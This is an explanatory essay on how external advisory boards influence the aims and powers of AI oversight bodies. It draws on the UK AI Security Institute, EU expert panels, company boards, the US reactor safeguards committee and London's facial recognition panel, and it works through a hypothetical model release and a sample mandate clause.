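# How external advisory boards set the aims of AI oversight bodies

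## What external advisory boards are and which AI oversight bodies have them

An external advisory board is a standing group of people, most of whom do not work for the organisation they advise. In AI, these boards mostly advise oversight bodies, which are teams, institutes, regulators or standards bodies whose job is to check AI systems or the people who build and use them. The British government gave its AI Safety Institute such a board in 2023, and the European Commission appointed two in June 2026 to help enforce the EU's AI Act. Companies have them too, including some frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. Most of these boards can only give advice, but a few can stop a product release or choose company directors.

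### Who decides what an institute tests for

When a government sets up an institute to evaluate AI models, someone has to decide whether it tests them for help with building weapons, for unfair treatment of people, or for both. In November 2023 British ministers launched the AI Safety Institute with a broad remit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Fifteen months later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Under the plan in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

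The minister made that decision, as the authority that created the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models, and that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. The operating staff, who make the daily decisions, do the testing. At the institute they are engineers and evaluators, part of a technical staff of more than 100 by its own count. Elsewhere, operating staff may be inspectors, content moderators or police officers.

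Ministers had named an advisory board of seven to "guide and shape" the work of the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), and the same board then moved to the institute. Civil servants on the taskforce answered to a senior official in the department, who reported to the department's top civil servant, so the board was outside the line of command. Kyle did not mention the board in his letter about the new focus, and the press release has a quotation from the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, but none from the board.

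Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had been about security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 launch text. The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned".

A body's mandate, which some organisations call a charter or terms of reference, is the written statement of what it is for and what it may do. It contains the body's aims, which are the results it should bring about or prevent, and its permitted actions, which are the steps it may take towards them. The UK government gave the institute the founding aim to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute's permitted actions include testing a model before its release,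 but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A minister can quickly change the institute's aim, but its staff can pursue the new aim only while the companies cooperate.

### Drafting, interpreting and raising an alarm

The founding aim was loose enough to cover weapons and bias alike. A board can influence aims of that sort in three ways.

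An advisory board can draft an oversight body's aims. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a board inside a company could write the strategy for releasing models, write a policy on research findings too dangerous to publish, or press for more safety research. At the British institute, a drafting board would have sent the minister a proposed list of risks to test for, and the minister could then have approved the list, changed it or set it aside.

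Interpretation starts from a text that someone else has adopted. Google's AI principles included the phrase "be socially beneficial", and Schuett and colleagues imagine a board ruling that releasing an easily misused model would breach it. A board can interpret in the abstract, by defining a term, or case by case. When the text is vague, interpreting it may be the more powerful role. Kyle's press release committed the institute to "the most serious risks". A board with the final say on which risks count as serious could bring bias back into the institute's work, or keep it out, without anyone changing the mandate.

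The remaining way is to raise an alarm. The board leaves the general aims alone, watches for a stated condition, and notifies someone with power when it holds. In the strongest version, that person must then act. Such arrangements often use a threshold, a level of measured risk or capability, set in advance, that triggers a stated action. One threshold in the AI Act uses computing effort as a stand-in for capability. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

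*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the EU's panel may issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to include the facts and the panel's reasons. The alert allows but does not require the Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand information from the company, evaluate the model and request measures. The Commission may also designate the model as one with systemic risk, and the company then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

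However a board works, whoever already held the formal power to adopt aims usually keeps it. In Britain, a minister holds that power. In the EU, legislators wrote the panel's tasks into the AI Act, and the Commission decides how to respond to the panel's alerts. In companies, the directors hold the power, and Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board usually cannot force them to do anything.

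Boards differ in how far their decisions bind the organisation. A decision is binding if the organisation has promised, or is legally required, to carry it out. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can make a binding ruling that a post must go back up on Facebook. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions. An override is a rule that lets another party set the board's decision aside. For example, a contract might let the company's directors do so if they reach the same voting majority as the board did.

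Even if a board's advice is not binding, the organisation may have a duty to respond, which means it must answer the advice in writing within a set time and give reasons for any refusal. For example, a ministry might have to reply to each recommendation within 60 days. Written answers also make it possible to calculate an adoption rate, the share of a board's recommendations that the organisation is counted as having carried out. If 30 out of 40 are counted, the rate is 75 percent, though the result depends heavily on who does the counting.

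Voting rules also matter because they determine how few members can decide for the whole board. The quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for a vote to count. If a board of ten has a quorum of six and decides by a majority of those present, four members can carry a decision.

### Directors, committees, auditors and regulators

A company's board of directors sets strategy, answers for the oversight of risk and can replace senior executives, none of which an advisory board can normally do. The two can be hard to tell apart, as with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, works outside the company as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the committee can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe, according to O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. But the committee consists of directors of the OpenAI Foundation,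 the nonprofit that controls the company, so its members hold their authority as directors rather than advisers.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also combines an advisory role with formal power. Its trustees are not directors, but they choose directors and, according to Anthropic, advise the company's leadership. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats on the company's board, one of them vacant. The trust can also stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

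An internal ethics committee consists of employees. The usual example is Microsoft's AETHER committee, whose members are senior engineering, research, consulting and legal staff. Schuett and colleagues argue that insiders get information more easily and know how the organisation works, but that management can disband an internal committee at will and its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice. The British board is meant to be external, but its seven founding members included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and the prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit. None of them worked for the taskforce, so the board was external to the taskforce, but most of its members were British government insiders.

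Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026 and stepped down within the year to join the company as an executive, according to Anthropic. Such moves are one reason boards have rules on conflicts of interest, meaning ties of money, employment or loyalty that could bias a member's judgement. An obvious example would be a board member owning shares in a company whose models the institute tests. Hogarth, a technology investor, had to declare any private interests under the code for members of public bodies, and DSIT publishes them in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

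Members with a conflict of interest usually recuse themselves, meaning they withdraw from the decision it affects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's committee in 2026 while working as an adviser at the US government centre that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself in his government job from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was one of the seven British advisers in 2023, which suggests that the pool of candidates is small.

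An auditor takes an organisation's aims as given, checks whether it complies with a standard, a law or its own policies, and reports the findings. A board can commission an audit. The same people sometimes both advise and audit, since experts from the EU's Scientific Panel may also carry out model evaluations.

A regulator has legal powers over the companies it oversees. Both the AI Office and the British institute evaluate models, but only the AI Office is a regulator. The Scientific Panel has to rely on the AI Office's powers. If a third of its members agree (20 on a full panel of 60), it can ask the AI Office to formally demand documents from a company, but the AI Office may refuse.

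### The main boards

The boards below differ greatly in size and power. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues gathered the figures for Meta, Google and Axon, a supplier of police equipment.

| Board | Body advised | Members | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board of the AI Security Institute | UK government evaluation institute | 7 at its founding in 2023 | Advice |
| Responsible AI Advisory Panel | UK Government Digital Service | 15, including the chair | Advice and challenge |
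| Scientific Panel | EU AI Office and national authorities | 60 | Advice, and alerts that open the Commission's powers |
| Advisory Forum | European Commission and the AI Board | 174 | Opinions on request |
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI | 4 in November 2025 | Can halt or delay releases |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | 5 in the original design | Fills four of seven directors' seats; advice |
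| Oversight Board | Meta | 22 | Binding decisions on content |
| Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Google | 8 | Advice; closed after a week |
| AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | Axon | 11 | Advice; effectively ended in 2022 |

Some of these fit the definition only loosely. The Government Digital Service builds AI products for the state but does not oversee anyone else's, and Meta's board rules on posts rather than AI models.

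### Why organisations create them

Organisations often appoint external advisers because they lack knowledge they need. The Frontier AI Taskforce said it brought leading AI researchers and security officials together on its board because a number of the risks of advanced AI touch on national security. Anthropic (2026) brought Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, into its trust partly for advice on how AI will affect workforces and economies. Other appointments are less clearly meant to fill a gap in expertise. The trust's next recruit, for example, was the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026).

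Organisations also set up boards to build trust, and this affects whom they choose. The European Commission picked the 174 members of its Advisory Forum from more than 700 applications across civil society, universities and industry. The members listed in the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* include a policy lead from the Trades Union Congress and the founder of the parenting site Mumsnet, neither of whom is there for technical review. *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), by the law firm CMS, lists trust among employees and the public as a benefit of having a board, along with help in preparing for regulation. The Commission has both of its boards because the EU's AI Act requires them.

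A company under commercial pressure may be tempted to cut corners on safety, and its directors, many of them part-time, depend on management for information. Schuett and colleagues see an outside board as a second source of advice, less influenced by the company's internal incentives. Anthropic gives much the same account of its trust, whose members hold no equity in the company.

Governments also have mixed incentives. When ministers announced the British institute's new focus, they used the same press release to announce a partnership with Anthropic to help the economy grow. The institute evaluates Anthropic's models. An adviser with no stake in the partnership is at least better placed to ask difficult questions about it.

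CMS lists drawbacks alongside the benefits: expense, management time, slower product releases, and the risk that everyone else in the organisation comes to treat ethics as the board's job.

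## Deciding how much authority the board has

An organisation that wants outside advisers has to decide what happens when they disagree with it. Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a company's board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The board's authority depends on several of these together. A board with a contractual right to stop a release may be unable to use it in time if only the company can call a meeting, or if the quorum is so high that the board rarely reaches it. Schuett and colleagues think no single design suits every company. They see the board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work others already do, so a company has to ask what the board could stop that the others would not.

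### Six degrees of authority

The table runs from the weakest authority to the strongest, although the last two are hard to rank.

| Authority | What usually creates it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Ministerial terms of reference, or a chief executive's decision | The minister or chief executive, alone |
| Compulsory consultation with published advice | Statute | The legislature |
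| Advice with a duty to respond | Regulation, terms of reference or contract | Whoever issued the regulation or terms; the parties to the contract |
| Alarm that starts a formal procedure | Statute, or a company's safety policy | The legislature; the company's directors |
| Binding decision or veto | Contract with a separate legal entity, company charter or statute | The parties to the contract; shareholders; the legislature |
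| Power to appoint directors | Company charter, sometimes together with a trust | Shareholders, by whatever majority the charter requires |

A board can have little power but a secure legal basis. The EU's Advisory Forum gives opinions on request, but the AI Act requires it to exist, so the Commission cannot abolish it alone. A company, by contrast, might give its board a veto in a contract that expires after a year.

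An invented case shows how the degrees of authority differ. A company plans to release a model in 14 days. Its evaluators find that the model sometimes gives working instructions for breaking into hospital networks. The chief executive believes the company's filters will catch most such requests, and she does not want to lose customers to a competitor. Seven of the nine members of the company's external board would oppose the release.

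If the board advises only on request, she decides whether it considers the matter at all. If she doesn't ask, the members may first hear of the model on release day. If she asks, they write to her on day 4, and she can read the letter and still release the model on day 14 as planned. The public learns nothing unless a member talks or resigns. Schuett and colleagues list public resignation among the non-legal ways to put pressure on a company, and nine of Axon's eleven advisers resigned in 2022. But each member can resign only once, and doing so leaves fewer critics on the board.

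### Compulsory consultation: the American reactor committee

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The Atomic Energy Commission then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reported internally that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The commission refused to show the report to Michigan's governor and offered it to its congressional overseers only in confidence, according to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026). In August the commission voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. Congress knew of the warning because the dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, had passed it on.

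Congress wrote the committee into law the next year. The 1957 act required it to review every application for a commercial nuclear plant and for some research and test reactors, and made its reports public except for classified material. The committee also had to advise on proposed safety standards and on the hazards of existing reactors. The commission had objected that publication would make members less candid. Congressional staff replied that it was unreasonable to expect experts to change the substance of their findings just because the public would see them. In 1962 Congress narrowed the review requirement a little, so that changes to existing permits and licences went to the committee only when the commission thought it advisable.

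The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating reactors in 1975. The NRC's staff draft a safety evaluation, which the committee discusses, mostly in public, before publishing a report. If the report recommends changes, the staff publish a response explaining what they will change or why they will not. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement. The committee cannot refuse a licence, but by the committee's own count, the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85 percent of its recommendations from the 2023 financial year, and the rest in part.

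In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to cut the personnel and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum required by statute, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues. The order left the committee and its reviews of new reactors in place because an act of Congress requires both. The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* lists the committee's minimum legal duties as reviewing and reporting on new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The commissioners may refer other work to it.

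Much of the committee's other work was based only on the NRC's own regulations, which the NRC can rewrite without Congress. In November 2026, it published a rule that does so. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter that welcomes the change, reports that the rule ends automatic review of 85 upcoming licence renewals and stops the committee from starting general reviews without the commissioners' approval. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections force the NRC to withdraw it. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, endorsed the rule, saying that it reflects the committee's mission (NRC announcement in Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

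Some of the cuts may be sensible. Bowen and colleagues, who include a former NRC chair, defend the committee, but even they had suggested reconsidering the compulsory review of renewals. They are more worried about who chooses the cases the committee reviews. The commissioners have a narrower range of technical expertise than the committee and would probably take advice from their staff, who might prefer that nobody examined their work. The president had also dismissed a commissioner without cause, and other commissioners told Congress they feared being dismissed too. Bowen and colleagues would let the committee itself decline reviews it considers unnecessary.

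A committee can also become less open without any change to its statute. NRC's *ACRS Procedures for Meetings* explains that the NRC revised the committee's subcommittee rules to conform to another presidential order, issued in February 2025, which put the NRC's rulemaking under White House review. When the committee advised on a wholesale revision of the licensing rules in July 2026, it relied partly on closed subcommittee sessions, according to ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). Over four earlier financial years, only 6.7 percent of its meetings had been completely closed. The effect on the committee's size is less clear. The transcript in NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026) lists nine members, down from 12 in 2023, but there were only ten in 2020.

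If a similar law applied to the invented company, the chief executive would have to send the board her evaluators' findings. The board would vote on day 4 and publish its objection on day 7, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. She could still release the model on day 14, but hospitals and regulators would have had a week to read the warning. The law would have to forbid release before the board reports, because otherwise she could release the model first and consult the board afterwards.

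### Making someone answer, or making someone else decide

The NRC's regulations also gave the commissioners 90 days to respond formally when the committee recommended a new rule. Gayed lists this deadline among the targets of the November rule. The NRC had imposed the duty on itself and could remove it in the same way. A minister who promises replies in a board's terms of reference can likewise withdraw that promise. A contract is somewhat safer because one side normally cannot change it alone before it expires.

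In the invented case, whether the duty to respond affects the release depends on when the reply is due. If the company has 30 days to answer advice that the board published on day 7, its answer is due on day 37, 23 days after the model's release. If the rules instead require an answer before release, the chief executive has to state publicly why she thinks the filters are good enough. She may delay the release to improve them, because her statement would look very bad if someone later used the model to help attack a hospital. But she may also have her lawyers write a reply with no substance, so the duty works better if it specifies what the answer must contain, such as the test results the company relies on.

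An alarm temporarily takes the release decision away from the chief executive. The EU panel's alerts do this by statute, but a company can do it with a safety policy that its directors adopt. Suppose the policy lets two thirds of the board suspend a release for 21 days, during which the directors must meet and vote. If seven of nine members vote for a suspension that starts on day 4, the directors have until day 25 to decide. They may well side with the chief executive, but she can no longer keep the findings from them. Outsiders may hear nothing about any of this unless the policy requires publication. The directors can also repeal the policy, possibly even during the 21 days, so a careful drafter would make any change take effect only after a delay.

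### Why a contract can bind a company

A veto is effective only if someone can hold the company to its promise to respect it. Schuett and colleagues explain that an external board can be a separate legal entity, either a nonprofit or a business, and can sign a contract that requires the company to follow the board's decisions. The contract may also include penalties if the company does not comply. Meta's board, whose rulings on content are binding, works through a trust and a separate company.

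An internal committee is part of the company, so no separate party can enforce its decisions if management ignores them. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make those decisions legally binding. The committee must rely on good relations with management or, when it opposes management, with the directors. Directors, such as the members of OpenAI's safety committee, can halt a release without a contract.

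Even an external board cannot physically prevent a release. According to Schuett and colleagues, the worst legal consequence for the company is contractual liability, which usually means paying for the breach. Suppose the release is worth $200 million to the invented company and the contract sets a penalty of $20 million. The company would be $180 million better off breaking its promise, before counting harm to its reputation. Courts in some countries can order a party to keep a promise instead of paying for the breach, but the board would need that order before day 14. If the company lets people download the model, a later order cannot retrieve their copies.

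If the company respects the veto, the release stops on day 4. The chief executive can have the model fixed, bring the board new evidence or ask the company's directors for an override. Suppose an override requires at least the same majority as the board's veto, which passed with seven votes out of nine, or 78 percent. Five of the seven directors would be only 71 percent, so she needs six. The public may learn less from a veto than from compulsory consultation. Unless the contract requires the board to publish its decisions, customers see only that the model is late, and only if the company had announced a date.

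### Choosing the directors

A company's charter can give outsiders the right to fill seats on its board of directors, as Anthropic's does for its trust. Schuett and colleagues mention this as a possible further role for an ethics board but do not analyse it. The right to appoint directors can influence every decision the company makes, including who runs it, but may be no help with a decision that must be made within a particular fortnight.

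If the hypothetical board has already chosen four of the company's seven directors, those four can meet within days and tell the chief executive to delay the model's release, or replace her. If the first seat it can fill opens next spring, the company will have released the model long before then. The four directors may also disagree with the board that chose them. Directors generally owe their duties to the company, and these four may find the chief executive's commercial argument convincing. Although the public learns who the new directors are, it seldom learns what they said about a release.

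Shareholders can usually take the power away by amending the charter, so how secure it is depends on what majority they need and whether the trustees must consent.

### Should outsiders have binding power?

Schuett and colleagues argue that giving outsiders a veto makes a company's promise to be careful easier to believe, because the company gives up control that it may later want back. They add that boards with binding authority are probably more effective, but they expect many companies to refuse because a veto would reduce their power. The promise is much less credible if the company can let the contract lapse after a year or override the board by a simple majority of its directors.

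Few boards can make binding decisions, so there is little evidence on whether a veto makes a board more effective. The reactor committee's record suggests that advice is sometimes enough. In 1959 it said it could not consider a proposed reactor at Piqua, Ohio, free of undue public hazard without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant accepted the recommendation. But the applicant also needed a licence from the commission that the committee advised. A chief executive who receives similar advice may not need anyone's permission to go ahead, so a veto probably adds more inside a company than at a regulator that can already refuse a licence.

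The objection that a board with a veto is unelected is much stronger in government than in a company. A company's chief executive is unelected too, so a veto there only means that a second unelected group has to agree. In government, a minister answers to parliament but an expert panel does not. A legislature can reduce the problem by giving the panel one narrow question, such as whether a test result has passed a threshold, and letting the minister override the answer with published reasons. Published advice without a veto avoids the problem and can even help elected politicians, who in the Michigan case had to fight for a report that the commission wanted to keep to itself.

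Boards can also slow an oversight body's work. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade group, complains that the reactor committee's reviews are lengthy and often repeat the staff's work. Bowen and colleagues found that the reviews took up a small part of the licensing process. For eight licences to build and operate reactors, an average of 2.5 months out of a total of 85 passed between the staff's advanced evaluation and the committee's report. The share was higher for two recent construction permits, at 10 and 13 percent, but the wait fell from 3.1 months for the first reactor to 1.4 months for the second, which was of the same type.

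These figures are less reassuring for AI, because the hypothetical company has 14 days and even 1.4 months would triple its schedule. A board can work faster if it sees test results as they come in and can call its own meetings. It also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If a release may go ahead when the board misses its deadline, the company gains by sending its documents late. If the release must wait for the board's answer, a few members can block it by staying away so that the board lacks a quorum.

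A powerful board may also make it less clear who is responsible. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board, which would be especially harmful if the board has time only for a quick check. They suggest making expectations clear and giving staff the right incentives. It would also help if the board could block releases but never approve them. The chief executive would then sign for every release and could not cite the board's silence as permission.

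Finally, someone has to oversee the board. Schuett and colleagues leave open who should do this but suggest a central organisation that would oversee several companies' boards. That organisation would need oversight too. If a company kept the right to dismiss members, it could remove anyone who voted against a release. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. Letting directors override the board offers some protection against bad decisions without removing any members. In the invented case, six directors could reverse the veto, and if both sides had to publish their reasons, outsiders could judge whether the board or the directors had made the mistake.

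## Writing the oversight body's aims and permitted actions

In the invented case, the outside board and the chief executive disagreed about whether a model was too dangerous to release. They had no agreed text to consult, because nobody had set a limit beforehand on how much help with hacking a model could give. A mandate can set that limit before a company has a product waiting. Its drafters choose which harms are in scope, turn each into something staff can observe, set a threshold and name the action that follows. They also decide who acts and by when, what the overseers may not do, and when to revise the text.

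### From a vague sentence to a full clause

Suppose a government sets up an institute to test AI models, and the first draft of its mandate reads:

> The institute will protect the public from serious AI risks.

The drafters first choose which harms the body will address. Schuett and colleagues point out that AI companies are often detached from the people their systems affect most, and ministries can be too. A hospital manager might tell the drafters that losing the surgery schedule for a day is as dangerous as losing patient records. If the drafters include attacks on hospital networks but leave biased hiring software to the equality regulator, they should write down both decisions so that staff at each body know what they are responsible for. They can also borrow definitions from existing law, as Meta's board does with human rights law.

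> The institute will reduce the risk that AI models help people attack hospital computer networks.

Nobody can observe that risk directly, so the institute needs a test. It builds 50 simulated hospital networks, unconnected to any real one, and replaces any that an untrained person can break into unaided. Testers without security training then get eight hours on each network with the model's help. An attempt succeeds if the tester opens patient records or shuts down the surgery schedule. The test only approximates the real danger, since attackers have more than eight hours and real hospitals have people defending them. But two evaluators who watched the same attempt would agree on whether it had succeeded.

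Setting the threshold is harder. Schuett and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" because someone has to decide what level of risk is acceptable, or "how fair is fair enough". Evaluators can at least calculate how often a model will land on the wrong side of a given threshold by chance. If the drafters choose five successes out of 50 and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 4 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and a model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has about a 2 percent chance of staying below it. The test is unreliable between those two rates. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent stays below the threshold 43 percent of the time, and if the company can ask for three runs, the model has an 82 percent chance of staying below it in at least one. The clause should therefore make the first complete run decisive.

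A precise threshold can still leave a gap. Under the terms of reference in the Western Australian Office of Digital Government's *AI Advisory Board* (2024), a state agency must submit an AI project to the board for review if the project has money from a particular digital fund, costs more than $5 million, or carries a remaining risk of "mid-range or higher". Anyone who sees the budget can check the cost, but the agency rates the risk itself. An agency therefore need not submit a $4.9 million project that has no money from the fund if it rates the remaining risk below mid-range. The drafters partly closed this gap by telling board members to look for projects that agencies should have submitted.

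The drafters next specify an action, which must be within the institute's powers. The British institute, for example, could not order a company to hold back a model. If the invented institute's statute lets it delay a release, the drafters have to choose between "may" and "must". If they write "may", the company will lobby the director not to delay its release. Writing "must" would delay every release that reaches the threshold, including those of some harmless models. One compromise is a short compulsory delay that the director can extend.

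The clause also has to name a person, because "the institute" cannot sign an order. If the head of testing is responsible, someone else must be able to act while she is on holiday. The drafters need to decide what happens if a deadline passes without action.

Limits on the overseers protect the company and its customers. Evaluators do not need to read customers' conversations to run a hacking test, and they should not publish working methods of attack or use the test as a pretext for telling the company what its model may say about politics. But drafters can take confidentiality too far. In Western Australia, board members may not give the media or the public any views, documents or information from the board's work without the explicit agreement of the chair, who is the state government's chief data officer. A board that is supposed to warn the public needs a narrower rule that covers only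 trade secrets, personal data and anything that would help an attacker.

Finally, the text needs a revision date. The Office of Digital Government provides for a review every two years or when necessary. Two years is a long time in AI, and a test that every new model fails, or every new model passes, no longer helps anyone to tell them apart. The full clause might read:

> 1. **Aim.** The institute will reduce the risk that AI models help people without security training attack hospital computer networks. Bias in hiring software is outside its scope.
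> 2. **Test.** Before a company releases a new model, the institute will test it on 50 simulated hospital networks, for eight hours each. An attempt succeeds if the tester opens patient records or shuts down the surgery schedule. The first complete run counts.
> 3. **Action.** If five or more attempts succeed, the head of testing must, within two working days, order the company to delay the release by ten working days. She must send the results to the company, the director and every member of the advisory board. If she is absent, her deputy must do both.
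> 4. **Extension.** The director may extend the delay once, to at most 30 working days in total, and must publish the reasons. Otherwise, the delay ends after ten working days.
> 5. **Limits.** Staff may not read customers' conversations, publish methods of attack or give the company any other order under this clause. If they find another grave danger, they may report it to the director and the board.
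> 6. **Revision.** The advisory board will review this clause every March. The minister may change it only after publishing the new text and waiting 30 days for the board's opinion. No change affects a test already under way.

The clause is far longer than the sentence it replaced, and it covers only one harm. It doesn't cover a model that helps people attack waterworks, for example, which is why staff can report other dangers. Some drafters will prefer a looser text for that reason, but a looser text lets whoever is in charge at the time decide the threshold.

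### What an automated monitor may read, flag and stop

The test ends when the company releases the model. After that, people may hold a million conversations with it every day, far more than any staff can read, so the company might have to use software to search them for attacks on hospitals.

Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations a day, ten of which are real attacks. It catches nine of the attacks and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other conversations, so it flags about 1,009 a day. If it could close accounts on its own, it would shut out about a thousand innocent people daily, presumably including some hospital staff asking how to defend their own networks. If human reviewers check every flag and need five minutes for each, they need 84 hours a day, or about eleven full-time people. The mandate has to provide for those reviewers or allow for a monitor that flags fewer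 conversations but misses more attacks.

> The company's monitor may read all conversations but may keep only those it flags. It must send each flagged passage to a trained reviewer. It may pause one account for up to four hours while the reviewer decides, but it may not shut down the model. The company will send the institute weekly counts of flags, pauses and confirmed attacks, without the conversations.

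The number of flags doesn't show how many attacks the monitor missed. The institute's staff could estimate this without reading real customers' conversations by planting fake attack conversations and counting how many the monitor finds.

### The London panel's five conditions

Live facial recognition is also an automated monitor. Cameras scan the faces of people in the street, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police want to find. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) had held ten trials by February 2019. The London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent group that advises the mayor, reviewed them and set five conditions for further use. The Mayor of London's *Ethics Panel sets out future framework for facial recognition software* (2019) summarises them:

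- The benefits to public safety must outweigh any public distrust.
- There must be evidence that the technology will not cause gender or racial bias in policing.
- Someone must assess and authorise each deployment as necessary and proportionate.
- Operators must have training and know that they are accountable.
- The Met and the mayor's policing office must both develop strict guidelines.

The panel also advised the Met to hold no more trials until it had fully reviewed two independent evaluations and was confident it could meet the conditions. The deputy mayor for policing promised to ensure that the recommendations "are addressed before further deployment".

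According to the Metropolitan Police's 2020 *Equality Impact Assessment*, the force accepted all five conditions. It did the most on authorisation and training: it wrote a procedure for authorising deployments, required an assessment of each deployment's effect on the local community, and made training compulsory for commanders and operators. Outsiders can check much of this because the force publishes its policies and impact assessments, which it reviews annually.

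The two documents word the condition on bias differently. In City Hall's summary, the technology must not generate bias, while in the Met's assessment it must not result in "unacceptable" bias. Neither sets a numerical limit. In the year to September 2025, the cameras falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether that breaches the condition depends on the racial make-up of the people who walked past. If 40 percent of them were Black, which is only a guess, a Black passer-by was six times as likely as anyone else to be falsely flagged. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about once in 80 such years. The make-up of the watchlist may matter too.

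The Met relies instead on tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. The software scores each possible match, and the Met sets the minimum score for an alert. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, published by the force, reports that the system was balanced by ethnicity and gender at the minimum scores the Met uses, typically 0.64 and never below 0.6. A scientist from the laboratory told MPs that bias against Black people appeared at lower minimum scores, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. Compliance therefore depends on a setting the police control. The panel's condition would require evidence that a lower minimum score is free of bias before the police used it, but the Met would judge that evidence itself because it decides whether to deploy the technology.

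The condition on benefits has the same weakness, because the panel did not specify how many arrests would make up for how much distrust, or whose distrust counted. The Met points to more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024 and to support from about 80 percent of Londoners. But the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, advised in 2019 that arrests alone were a poor measure of effectiveness. In the survey behind the panel's report, 57 percent of Londoners found police use acceptable, while 63 percent of Black and 56 percent of Asian respondents opposed it.

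A University of Essex report in July 2019 raised concerns about proportionality and human rights in the Met's use of live facial recognition. The Met answered that a court had since found South Wales Police's use of the technology lawful, and in early 2020 it moved from trials to regular deployments. The Biometrics Commissioner, an independent official, objected that the ruling did not give police unrestricted permission to use it, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics and Information Commissioners criticize live facial recognition deployment across London*. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling, partly because South Wales Police had left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Met won its own case in 2026, when a court found that its policy had clear and effective safeguards.

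The Met wrote its own guidelines and sought the cooperation of the mayor's office. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, urged Londoners to oppose the technology. Kaya Comer-Schwartz, the current deputy mayor for policing, replied in a 2026 letter, included in the London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett AM live facial recognition consultation response*, that the decision to use it was solely the Met's. Her office observes the Met's internal board and uses the panel's work to decide what to examine. In June the Met's commissioner announced a further expansion, and the campaign group Liberty (2026) complained that the law to govern it did not yet exist.

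The panel probably influenced how officers prepare for a deployment. It had much less control over whether deployments happened, because its conditions on benefit and bias left the police to judge their own compliance.

### The EU experts who lost their red lines

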